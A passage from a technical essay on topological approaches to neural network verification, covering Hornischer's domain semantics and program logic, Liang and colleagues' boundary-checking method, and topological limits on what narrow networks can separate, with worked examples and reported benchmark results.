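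The property "negative" breaks the first condition for the rule |x|, because 0.8 is reachable both from −0.8 and from itself. In any deterministic system, two runs that reach the same state are identical from then on, so the two conditions together allow only properties that never change during a run, such as "this network will end up in stable state A". Such properties may be useful for a network that retrieves stored patterns, but the logic cannot describe a property that training is supposed to change.

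### Understanding one network or a whole class

*Dynamical Systems via Domains*, Hornischer's 2021 doctoral thesis, distinguishes specific from structural understanding. Specific understanding is about a single network, such as why it classified an image as a stop sign. Structural understanding is about a class of networks, such as when two of them should count as equivalent or how to combine them without retraining. The thesis aims at structural understanding, whereas a verifier gives a specific answer about one network and one specification.

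The thesis also explains why observations come before states. Measuring a thermostat's temperature and its flow of hot water only narrows its state to a region. These regions act like the symbols of an ordinary program. Hornischer's main idea is that a network's behaviour is the limit of such symbolic descriptions as the measurements improve.

### Building a domain from observations

Hornischer (2022), in *Dynamical Systems via Domains*, an abstract with the same title as the thesis, summarises the construction. For the training example it works as follows:

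1. Choose finitely many observations, each of which is a set of states, so that every state belongs to at least one. We again use "low" (L) and "high" (H).
2. Choose a number of moments at which to observe the system. With two moments, there are four possible results: LL, LH, HL and HH. (If observations overlap, a state may fit several sequences, and its result is the set of all of them.)
3. Form all non-empty sets of results, of which there are 15 here. A set with a single result is precise information, and the set of all four is no information. Sets with fewer results therefore stand higher in the order.
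4. Define a map on these sets. Given a set, take all states whose result belongs to it, apply T to each, and collect their new results. The map sends {LH} to {HL, HH}, because the weight is now high and the next step depends on a target that nobody has observed yet.

The construction needs sets because one result can lead to several, as step 4 shows. The map is Scott-continuous because more precise information about the present never gives less precise information about the next state. On a finite domain, this is all Scott-continuity requires.

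We can refine the description by observing for longer or by using smaller regions, and in this example we need both. A long observation reveals the targets, because the weight becomes high exactly when the latest target is 1. But however long we observe, we learn only whether the starting weight was low or high. We need smaller regions to locate it more precisely. With 2ᵏ equal regions and n moments, there are 2ᵏ⁺ⁿ⁻¹ possible results.

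An element of the limit domain consists of one set of results at each level of refinement, with the finer sets agreeing with the coarser ones. The most precise elements represent exact states and need exact successors, but the finite maps often return several possibilities. Hornischer proves that there is a best map on the limit domain. It is Scott-continuous and at least as informative as each finite map, and it sends most precise elements to most precise elements.

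### Recovering the system

The first main theorem of the 2022 abstract is that the most precise elements, together with this map, form a dynamical system isomorphic to the original. That is, the states of the two systems correspond one to one and move in the same way, except on a set with probability zero. This version of the theory attaches probabilities to the states, which can describe random starting weights and randomly drawn data.

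The training example shows why the theorem needs an exception. The regions [1/4, 1/2), [3/8, 1/2), [7/16, 1/2) and so on shrink toward a value "just below 1/2". The limit domain has maximally precise elements for this value, but no weight has this value.

The exception matters for verification because a single counterexample usually has probability zero. If a requirement fails at only one starting weight, the theorem does not guarantee that it also fails in the recovered system. A violation with some margin is more likely to carry over, because in a continuous system it covers a small region around the counterexample, and that region normally has positive probability.

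The second theorem is that the two constructions, from systems to domains and back, are adjoint. Rounding down gives a simple example of this relation. For a whole number n and a real number x,

n ≤ x exactly when n ≤ ⌊x⌋

where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down. We can therefore answer a question about the real number x by looking only at a whole number. In Hornischer's theorem, maps that preserve structure take the place of "≤". The maps from the system that a domain D models to a system X correspond exactly to the maps from D to the domain of X. We can then study how systems relate to each other by studying their domains. This helps with structural questions, but it doesn't tell us whether a particular network meets a specification.

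The first theorem also implies that every system in this theory has a counterpart with a compact state space and a continuous rule. The counterpart is continuous even when the original system jumps, as a classifier must somewhere. Take the rule that sends x to 1 if x is at least 0, and to 0 otherwise. Once "at least 0" is one of the observations, the new space separates 0 from all negative numbers, including −0.000001. The rule is continuous there because the two sides of the jump are no longer close together. So continuity in the new space does not show that the original system is robust to small changes in x.

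### If A now, then B next

In the 2024 abstract, Hornischer adds a program logic. The Hoare triple {A} T {B} means that whenever we observe A now, we observe B next. Let T⁻¹(B) be the set of states that T sends into B. The triple is true exactly when

A ⊆ T⁻¹(B)

For the rule T(x) = |x|, let A and B each be either "negative" or "not negative":

| Now (A) | Next (B) | States that T sends into B | True? |
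|---|---|---|---|
| negative | not negative | all | yes |
| not negative | not negative | all | yes |
| negative | negative | none | no |
| not negative | negative | none | no |

We can chain such rules. In the training example, if the next two targets are both 1, then after one step the weight is at least 1/2 and the next target is 1. From any such state, one more step makes the weight at least 3/4. Together, these two rules prove that two targets of 1 in a row bring the weight to at least 3/4, whatever it was before.

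A rule of the form "if A now, then A next" means that the system never leaves A once it is there. Safety certificates for controllers already rely on this condition.

{A} T {B} is an ordinary specification with precondition A and postcondition B, with T in place of the network. For a recurrent ReLU network, T consists of weighted sums and ReLUs, so an existing verifier can check the specification if A and B are linear conditions. Training is harder to verify because a deep network's update multiplies weights together. Neither case requires constructing a domain first.

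### Stone duality

The logic describes a system by its properties, and the domain describes it by approximations to its states. By Stone duality, the two descriptions contain the same information.

The properties in the 2024 logic are the sets of states that are both open and closed. "And", "or" and "not" turn such properties into others of the same kind, so they form what logicians call a Boolean algebra. Stone's theorem recovers the states from this algebra alone. A state becomes a complete and consistent list of answers, which means that:

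- every property gets either "yes" or "no", and its negation gets the opposite answer
- if two properties get "yes", so does their conjunction
- if a property gets "yes", so does everything that follows from it

In the space of infinite sequences of 0s and 1s, each of these properties depends on only finitely many digits. A list specifies whether the nth digit is 1 for every n, so it determines exactly one sequence. Conversely, every sequence determines one list.

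The theorem requires a compact space, meaning one where a collection of closed sets has a point in common whenever every finite selection from it does. Without compactness, a consistent list of answers can describe no state. For example, the answers "above 1", "above 2", "above 3" and so on are consistent among the whole numbers, because any finite selection of them holds for some whole number, but no whole number satisfies them all.

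The duality also covers the rule for the next state. Write □B for "B will hold next", which is the set T⁻¹(B). The operator □ preserves "and", "or" and "not", and every operator that does so comes from exactly one continuous rule. If we treat the weight in the training example as a sequence of binary digits, these equations describe how it changes:

□(the first digit is 1) = the next target is 1

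□(the second digit is 1) = the first digit is 1

□(the next target is 1) = the target after that is 1

These equations, together with the corresponding ones for all later digits and targets, completely determine the training process. Someone who knows only the algebra can therefore reconstruct both the states and the rule.

The triple {A} T {B} becomes the formula "not A, or □B", which must hold in every state. Any rule derived by calculating in the algebra is therefore true of the system. Hornischer regards this as a form of partial correctness, the corresponding theorem for ordinary programs. He also proves that the construction of domains has a left adjoint, and that the two undo each other on suitable systems and domains.

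### An interval has no clean cuts

The 2024 version requires a zero-dimensional state space, which means that every open set is a union of sets that are both open and closed. The interval from −1 to 1 does not qualify because it is connected, so only the empty set and the whole interval are both open and closed. "Negative", for example, is open but not closed, and "not negative" is closed but not open. On this interval, the logic could express only "never" and "always". The table for |x| is mathematically correct, but the 2024 version cannot use its observations unless we first change the state space.

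One way to change the state space is to replace numbers with their binary digits. The number 1/2 then becomes two separate states, 0.1000… and 0.0111…. Another way is to use only the numbers that a computer can store. There are finitely many of these, so every set of them is both open and closed. But then a single cover with one region per state describes the system exactly, so we don't need a limit.

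*Universal Analog Computation* (Hornischer, 2025) describes a general method for extending any continuous rule on a space such as ℝⁿ to a system with a compact, zero-dimensional state space. The original states stay distinct and move as before, but the method adds open sets to the original space, which undermines the reading of open sets as confirmable properties. For example, if "x is not negative" becomes an open property, it should be confirmable, but no measurement can confirm it when x is exactly 0.

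The 2022 version avoids the problem by using measurable sets, which are roughly the sets that have a well-defined probability. "Negative" and "not negative" are both measurable, so the table for |x| works without changing the interval. The drawback is that the theorem ignores sets of states with probability zero. The 2022 version therefore seems better suited to random training runs, and the 2024 version to digital systems where guarantees must have no exceptions.

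### A program calculus

A semantics usually starts with a programming language and explains what its programs mean. *A Program Calculus for Dynamical Systems* (Weigert, 2023), a master's thesis that Hornischer co-supervised, instead starts with the semantics and derives a language from it. The language is a type theory, a formal language in which every expression has a type. Each type stands for a domain of observations, and each expression describes a way to map the elements of one domain to elements of another.

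Weigert's domains are simpler than Hornischer's because they record only which observation can follow which in a single step, not longer sequences. This can lose information at first. Suppose every state in A moves to the left half of B, and only states in the right half of B move to C. The one-step record contains "A, then B" and "B, then C", so it wrongly appears that some state goes from A through B to C. Recording three observations in a row would correct the mistake, and so would splitting B into its two halves. According to Weigert, the two approaches capture the same amount of information in the limit.

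The thesis contains two type theories. The first covers finite domains and is sound and complete for them. The second also covers infinite domains and can express every computable function. Weigert proves that the second theory is sound but does not claim that it is complete.

A Hopfield network, for example, has neurons that are either on or off, and it can correct a damaged pattern by moving step by step towards a stored one. Weigert treats the starting pattern as the input and the stable state as the output. This works if the neurons update one at a time. If two neurons copy each other at the same moment, they can alternate for ever between "on, off" and "off, on". Weigert's semantics can still describe such a network, because it defines the network's meaning as its whole behaviour and doesn't need a final output.

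Weigert calls the work a proof of concept. The thesis only sketches its two applications, a language for programming with dynamical systems and a logic for reasoning about them.

### Is there a universal system?

A universal Turing machine can simulate every other Turing machine. The 2025 paper examines whether something similar exists for networks and other analog computers. In one definition it considers, a system is universal if every other system is an image of it under a map that may merge states but preserves how they change over time.

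The paper also allows rules with several possible next states. We can then leave the data out of the training example and list the possible next weights:

T(w) = {w/2, (w + 1)/2}

Hornischer proves that a universal system exists for such nondeterministic rules, again on compact, zero-dimensional spaces. It is the only universal system that is also homogeneous, meaning that any two ways of reducing it to the same finite system differ only by a symmetry of the universal system. Hornischer also connects these systems with domain theory by translating them into certain ordered sets with Scott-continuous maps.

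No deterministic system is universal for all deterministic systems. Deterministic systems are built from shift spaces, which are sets of infinite sequences. Each sequence is a state, and the next state is the same sequence without its first symbol. There are uncountably many shift spaces, too many for the construction to combine. Hornischer therefore starts from a countable class, such as the shift spaces defined by a finite list of forbidden words. A universal system then exists for all limits of shift spaces in that class.

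This restricted universal system has the shadowing property, which guarantees that some exact run, perhaps from a slightly different start, stays close to the run computed with rounding. In the training example, rounding does little harm because every step halves the existing error. Under a rule that doubles differences, however, the computed run soon departs from the exact run with the same start, so the guarantee is more useful. But images of a system with the shadowing property need not have it, so the theorem does not show that a particular network tolerates rounding.

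### How many observations would a real network need?

Halving the range of each parameter once would give 2^275 regions, about 6 × 10^82, even for the drone benchmark's network with 275 parameters. The observations don't have to divide every parameter's range, though. Hornischer suggests observing whether the network, with its current weights, classifies a given image correctly.

Ten images give up to 1,024 combinations of right and wrong answers. Building the domain requires checking about a million pairs of combinations to find which can follow which. For each pair, we must determine whether some choice of weights and batch of data leads from the first combination to the second. This is a search for a counterexample over all weights of the network, with the training step in place of the network's output. Observing real training runs would reveal some transitions but could not prove that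 the others never happen.

Even a complete record might not be useful. With the observations "low" and "high", every transition in the training example is possible, so the record rules out nothing. We got an informative rule only by also observing the next target, which we knew to do because we had the update formula. The theory guarantees that finer observations eventually describe the system, but it gives no method for choosing a few good ones.

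There appears to be no tool that computes these domains for a trained network, and no published case study. Other logics for dynamical systems have become practical. André Platzer's differential dynamic logic, which the controller method VerSAILLE uses to prove which actions are safe, has a theorem prover, KeYmaera X. People have used it to verify the collision-avoidance system ACAS X and the navigation of ground robots. They write a model of the system and prove rules about it without building a domain of observations. A good first test of Hornischer's semantics would be whether the domain of a recurrent network with a few neurons reveals a useful rule that nobody had thought to give a verifier.

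## Do topological properties of a network make it easier to verify?

No tool implements Hornischer's semantics yet, but another topological idea has become a working verification method. In *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives* (2023), Liang, Ren and colleagues show that for some networks a verifier only has to check the boundary of the input set. They adapted the method from earlier work on differential equations.

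### From the boundary to the interior

A point is in the interior of a set if some ball around it lies entirely inside the set. It is on the boundary if every ball around it contains points both inside and outside the set. The boundary of the interval from −1 to 1 consists of its two endpoints, and the boundary of a square consists of its four edges.

The method works for networks that are homeomorphisms (continuous one-to-one maps whose inverses are also continuous) and for networks that are open maps (maps that send every open set to an open set). If a homeomorphism has as many outputs as inputs, a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees that it is open on the interior of the input set, so one proof covers both kinds.

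Let K be the compact set of inputs that satisfy the precondition, S the set of outputs that satisfy the postcondition, and N a continuous network that is open on the interior of K. The proof has two steps:

1. Every boundary point of the output set N(K) comes from the boundary of K. Let y be such a point. N(K) is compact, so it contains its boundary, and y = N(x) for some x in K. If x were in the interior of K, a small open ball around x would lie in K. N would send the ball to an open set that contains y and lies in N(K), so y would be in the interior of N(K), which it is not.
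2. If N sends the boundary of K into S, it sends all of K into S, provided that S has no holes. Suppose some output y lay outside S. Without holes, a path leads from y to points as far away as we like and never enters S. N(K) is bounded, so the path must leave it somewhere. The point where it leaves is on the boundary of N(K), so by step 1 it comes from the boundary of K and lies in S. But the path never enters S.

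To see why holes matter, let N return its input unchanged, let K be the disc of radius 1, and let S be the ring of points in K at least 0.5 from its centre. The boundary of K lies in S, but the centre of K does not.

Liang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring S to be simply connected, which means that S is in one piece and any loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving it. This rules out a ring in the plane, but not a thick spherical shell in three dimensions. The shell is simply connected because a loop can slide around the cavity, yet checking only the surface of a solid ball would still miss that its centre lies in the cavity, outside S. The proof instead needs every point outside S to have a path to infinity that avoids S. Boxes and all other convex sets meet this condition, so the gap does not affect the experiments, where S was always a box.

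### Where the small network folds

The function f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) passes the boundary check for the specification "f(x) is at least 0.5 for every x from −1 to 1", because f is 1 at both ends of the interval. But f(0) = 0, so the specification is false. The permitted outputs, from 0.5 upwards, have no holes, and the check gives the wrong answer because f folds the interval at 0. It sends the open interval from −0.1 to 0.1 to the numbers from 0 up to but not including 0.1, and this set is not open because it contains 0 but no negative numbers.

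ReLU by itself breaks the condition, because it sends every number between −2 and −1 to 0. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant such as 0.01, is strictly increasing and therefore open, as are sigmoid and tanh. But with leaky ReLUs, the small network computes 0.99·|x|, which still folds at 0. This happens because one input feeds two hidden units, whose values trace a bent line in the plane, and the output layer turns the bend into a fold.

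Liang and colleagues prove that a network is an open map under three conditions:

- No layer has more units than the layer before it.
- Every weight matrix has full rank, so no unit's weights are a combination of the weights of other units in its layer.
- The activation functions are continuous and strictly monotonic.

Under the first two conditions, a layer's weighted sums can move in every direction, so a small ball of inputs covers a small ball of sums. The activation then stretches or squeezes each coordinate without folding it. Each layer is therefore an open map, and so is the whole network, because a composition of open maps is open.

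A program can check these conditions quickly by computing the ranks of the matrices. Homeomorphisms take more work to detect, unless the network's design guarantees them. The design of a neural ODE, a network that moves its input along the solution of a differential equation, guarantees a homeomorphism because two solutions never meet. For other networks with equally many inputs and outputs, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic on the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output changes with each input. If this shows that the Jacobian's determinant is nonzero everywhere in K, they conclude that the network is a homeomorphism. They don't apply this test to ReLU networks, because ReLU has no derivative at 0.

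Their conclusion goes too far, because a non-zero determinant rules out folds but not overlaps between distant parts of K. The map

(x, y) → (eˣ cos 4y, eˣ sin 4y)

has a non-zero determinant everywhere, but for y from −1 to 1 it wraps more than once around the origin, so some outputs come from two different inputs. Fortunately, a non-zero determinant does make a map open, and the proof above needs nothing more, so the boundary check is still sound.

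If a network folds only in some places, the verifier can skip the parts of the interior where the network is open and check everything else. For the small network, it could skip the numbers between 0.01 and 0.99 and those between −0.99 and −0.01, leaving the two ends and a short interval around 0, which contains the counterexample. In an example with two inputs and seven tanh units, Liang and colleagues cut the input square into 40,000 small squares. The determinant test succeeded on 31,473 of them, and 9,071 still needed checking, including some that passed the test but touch the boundary.

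### Times and gains in tightness

Liang and colleagues compared checking the boundary with checking the whole input set, using the same bounding method for both. They cut the sets into more and more pieces until the proof succeeded. These are the times for the successful attempts:

| Network | Whole set | Boundary method |
|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, 2 inputs | 671 s, 49 pieces | 221 s, 16 pieces |
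| Sigmoid, 2 inputs, 5 hidden layers of 10 | 95.5 s, 64 pieces | 28.5 s, 20 pieces |
| Sigmoid, 3 inputs, 5 hidden layers of 5 | 5.7 s, 8 pieces | 4.1 s, 6 pieces |
| Sigmoid with folds, 2 inputs, 3 hidden layers | 47.3 s, 50 pieces | 35.6 s |

The last time includes 10.4 seconds spent finding the part to skip. The boundary method can be slower for the same number of cuts. On the neural ODE without cuts, checking the four edges took 29.9 seconds and checking the whole square took 3.3 seconds, and neither produced a proof. On a 12-input neural ODE that models a cart balancing a pole, the boundary method succeeded without cuts after about two hours. The whole-set method failed without cuts, and the paper does not report a time for it with cuts.

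*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the work, included a larger network with two inputs and ten hidden layers of 100 sigmoid units. With DeepZ, a faster tool based on zonotopes, the boundary proof took 0.06 seconds and the whole-set proof took 0.74 seconds.

The 2023 experiments on open maps used six networks with random weights and between 4 and 80 inputs. They measured how much the boundary method narrowed the computed output ranges, but did not test whether it helped prove a specification. On the two smallest networks, the ranges from interval arithmetic shrank by 6% to 11% on average. The ranges from Verisig 2.0, which approximates networks with polynomials, shrank by 24% to 81%. For DeepZ, Liang and colleagues claim reductions of 25% to 40%, but the averages in their tables range from 2% to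 23%. On the two networks with 80 inputs, the reduction was at most 6%.

These results support the theorem, but the networks were small and many were untrained. The experiments also compared against methods that cut the input set evenly, not against a verifier such as α,β-CROWN that optimises its bounds and chooses its splits. Liang and colleagues leave combining their method with the leading verifiers for later work.

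### A box has many faces

A box with n inputs has 2n faces. Each face fixes one input and leaves the other n − 1 free. If we cut every side into k parts, the whole box has kⁿ pieces and the boundary has 2n · kⁿ⁻¹, so the boundary has

2n/k

times as many pieces as the box. With two inputs and 100 parts per side, this means 400 pieces instead of 10,000, and one of the examples in the paper has exactly these numbers. The aircraft collision-avoidance networks have five inputs, so with ten parts per side the box and its boundary both have 100,000 pieces.

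The input box for a digit image with 784 pixels has 1,568 faces, each with 783 free pixels. Even without cuts, the verifier would have to solve 1,568 problems that are almost as hard as the original. The boundary may need fewer cuts, as it did in the experiments, but fixing one pixel out of 784 hardly tightens the bounds.

The method therefore looks most useful for controllers with two or three inputs. These are also the networks for which ordinary splitting is cheapest.

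### A disc inside a ring

An open network with a single output has no peaks or valleys inside the input set, so its worst input is always on the boundary. This makes the network easier to verify but limits what it can compute. Suppose the output should be positive on a disc of radius 1/3 and negative on a surrounding ring, between 2/3 and 1 from the centre. The circle of radius 0.8 lies in the ring, so the output should be negative there. By the boundary theorem, it would then be negative everywhere inside that circle, including on the inner disc, where it should be positive. Certified training also tends to reduce accuracy, but no training method can make an open network separate these two classes.

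Olah (2014), in *Neural Networks, Manifolds, and Topology*, used the same disc and ring to argue that a network of any depth needs a layer with at least three units to separate them. With at most two units per layer and an activation such as tanh, there are two cases. If every weight matrix is invertible, each layer only deforms the plane, so the ring still surrounds the disc at the end and no straight line can separate them. If some matrix is not invertible, that layer flattens the plane along some direction. Any line through the disc also crosses the ring, so points from both classes end up in the same place.

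Olah notes that ReLU layers are not homeomorphisms, so this argument doesn't cover them. Johnson (2018) proves in *Deep, Skinny Neural Networks are not Universal Approximators* that if a network has at least two inputs and no hidden layer wider than the input, every connected piece of every level set extends to infinity. A level set is the set of inputs on which the output has a given value. This theorem does cover ReLU, because one-to-one functions can approximate ReLU arbitrarily closely.

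A network that separated the disc from the ring would violate this theorem. Its output would have to be zero somewhere between them, and the piece of the level set containing that point could not cross the ring, where the output is negative, so it could not reach infinity. *ResNet with one-neuron hidden layers is a Universal Approximator* (2018) shows that the region where such a ReLU network is positive has either zero or infinite area (or volume). This related result alone would not rule out separating the disc from the ring, because the output could become positive again beyond the ring.

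Three hidden ReLUs are enough:

g(x, y) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−0.5x + 0.866y) + ReLU(−0.5x − 0.866y)

The three units respond to directions 120 degrees apart. At distance r from the centre, g lies between about 0.866r and r. So g is at most 0.34 on the disc and at least 0.57 on the ring, and a threshold of 0.45 separates the two.

### Folding as a design tool

In *Low-dimensional topology of deep neural networks*, Ren and Lim (2026) extend the argument to classes linked like two rings of a chain. The linking number counts how many times one closed curve winds through another. It is a whole number, so it can change only if the curves touch. If a plane separates two curves, each can shrink to a point on its own side, so their linking number is zero.

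A network with three inputs and three units per layer cannot bring the linking number to zero if its activations are monotonic. An increasing activation never reverses the order of two coordinates. If every point moves in a straight line from its position before the activation to its position after it, points of different curves therefore do not collide on the way, and the linking number stays the same, unless the activation maps them to the same point. A decreasing activation can change only the linking number's sign. Invertible weight matrices also preserve it up to sign, and non-invertible ones make linked curves intersect. The disc and ring are the two-dimensional version, with a point inside a circle.

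The network can escape by folding, and Ren and Lim use the function that the small network computes:

|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x)

A residual network, or ResNet, can compute |x| as x + 2·ReLU(−x) in one step because its skip connections add a layer's input to its output. Two units per layer are then enough to separate the disc from the ring. After folding both coordinates, |x| + |y| is at most 0.48 on the disc and at least 0.66 on the ring. But this network would fail the boundary check, as the small network does, because |x| + |y| is at least 1 on the circle of radius 1 and 0 at the centre. Invertible residual networks avoid such folds by limiting how fast the added part can change. For instance, x + 0.5·ReLU(−x) is strictly increasing.

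Ren and Lim trained networks with three units per layer on two thickened, linked rings, 30 times at each depth. The best plain ReLU network reached 92.8% accuracy. ResNets reached 100% at every depth from 3 to 8 layers, and the best networks with GELU, a smooth activation that dips slightly for some negative inputs, reached 100% at depths from 5 to 12. But a network that can fold may still not learn the right folds in training. On ten pairs of linked spheres in five dimensions, the best ReLU network reached 87.9% without skip connections and 85.4% with them.

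The evidence from photographs is weaker. Ren and Lim reduced CIFAR-10 images from 3,072 numbers to three and looked for linked loops between classes. They found links consistently between deer and dogs but rarely between frogs and ships. In networks without skip connections, the best non-monotonic activation was 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the best monotonic one on deer and dogs, and 0.1 points more accurate on frogs and ships. But reducing the images to three dimensions can create links that do not exist in the original data, and deer and dogs are also harder to tell apart for other reasons. Ren and Lim call the evidence correlational.

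They advise designers to make a layer slightly wider than the input before narrowing the network, or to use non-monotonic activations, skip connections or attention. Most large networks already have several of these features. Like Healy's analysis of LAPART, the theorem identifies something a design cannot represent, and it is most relevant to networks with a narrow layer and no connections that bypass it.

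### Is the output space a quotient of the input space?

In online discussions, people sometimes claim more generally that a network's output space is a quotient of its input space. A quotient is the space made by gluing certain points together, here all inputs that give the same output. A set in the quotient is open if the inputs that make up its points form an open set. For the small network on the interval from −1 to 1, gluing each x to −x folds the interval in half and leaves a copy of the interval from 0 to 1, which is the set of outputs.

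The claim is true for every continuous network on a compact input set, if "output space" means the set of outputs the network can produce. Each glued point corresponds to exactly one output, which gives a continuous one-to-one map from the quotient onto the set of outputs. The quotient is compact because the input set is compact. As Liang and colleagues note in another context, a continuous one-to-one map from a compact space onto a set in Euclidean space has a continuous inverse.

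The claim can fail without compactness. A ReLU network with one input and two outputs can trace the edge of a triangle once as the input runs from 0 up to but not including 3. No two inputs give the same output, so the quotient glues no points together and is still an interval. But the outputs form a closed loop, because they approach the output at 0 as the input approaches 3.

Even where the claim holds, it does not help prove a specification. The networks |x| and |x| + 1 glue together the same inputs, x and −x, so their quotients are identical. But on the interval from −1 to 1, only |x| satisfies the specification that outputs stay below 1.5, because the outputs of |x| + 1 go up to 2.

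It would be more useful to know which inputs a particular network maps to the same output. If an image of a stop sign and an image of an empty road produce the same output, no later step that receives only this output can distinguish them. But searching for such a pair requires comparing two runs of the network, as in a test of monotonicity, and proving that none exists requires a verifier.
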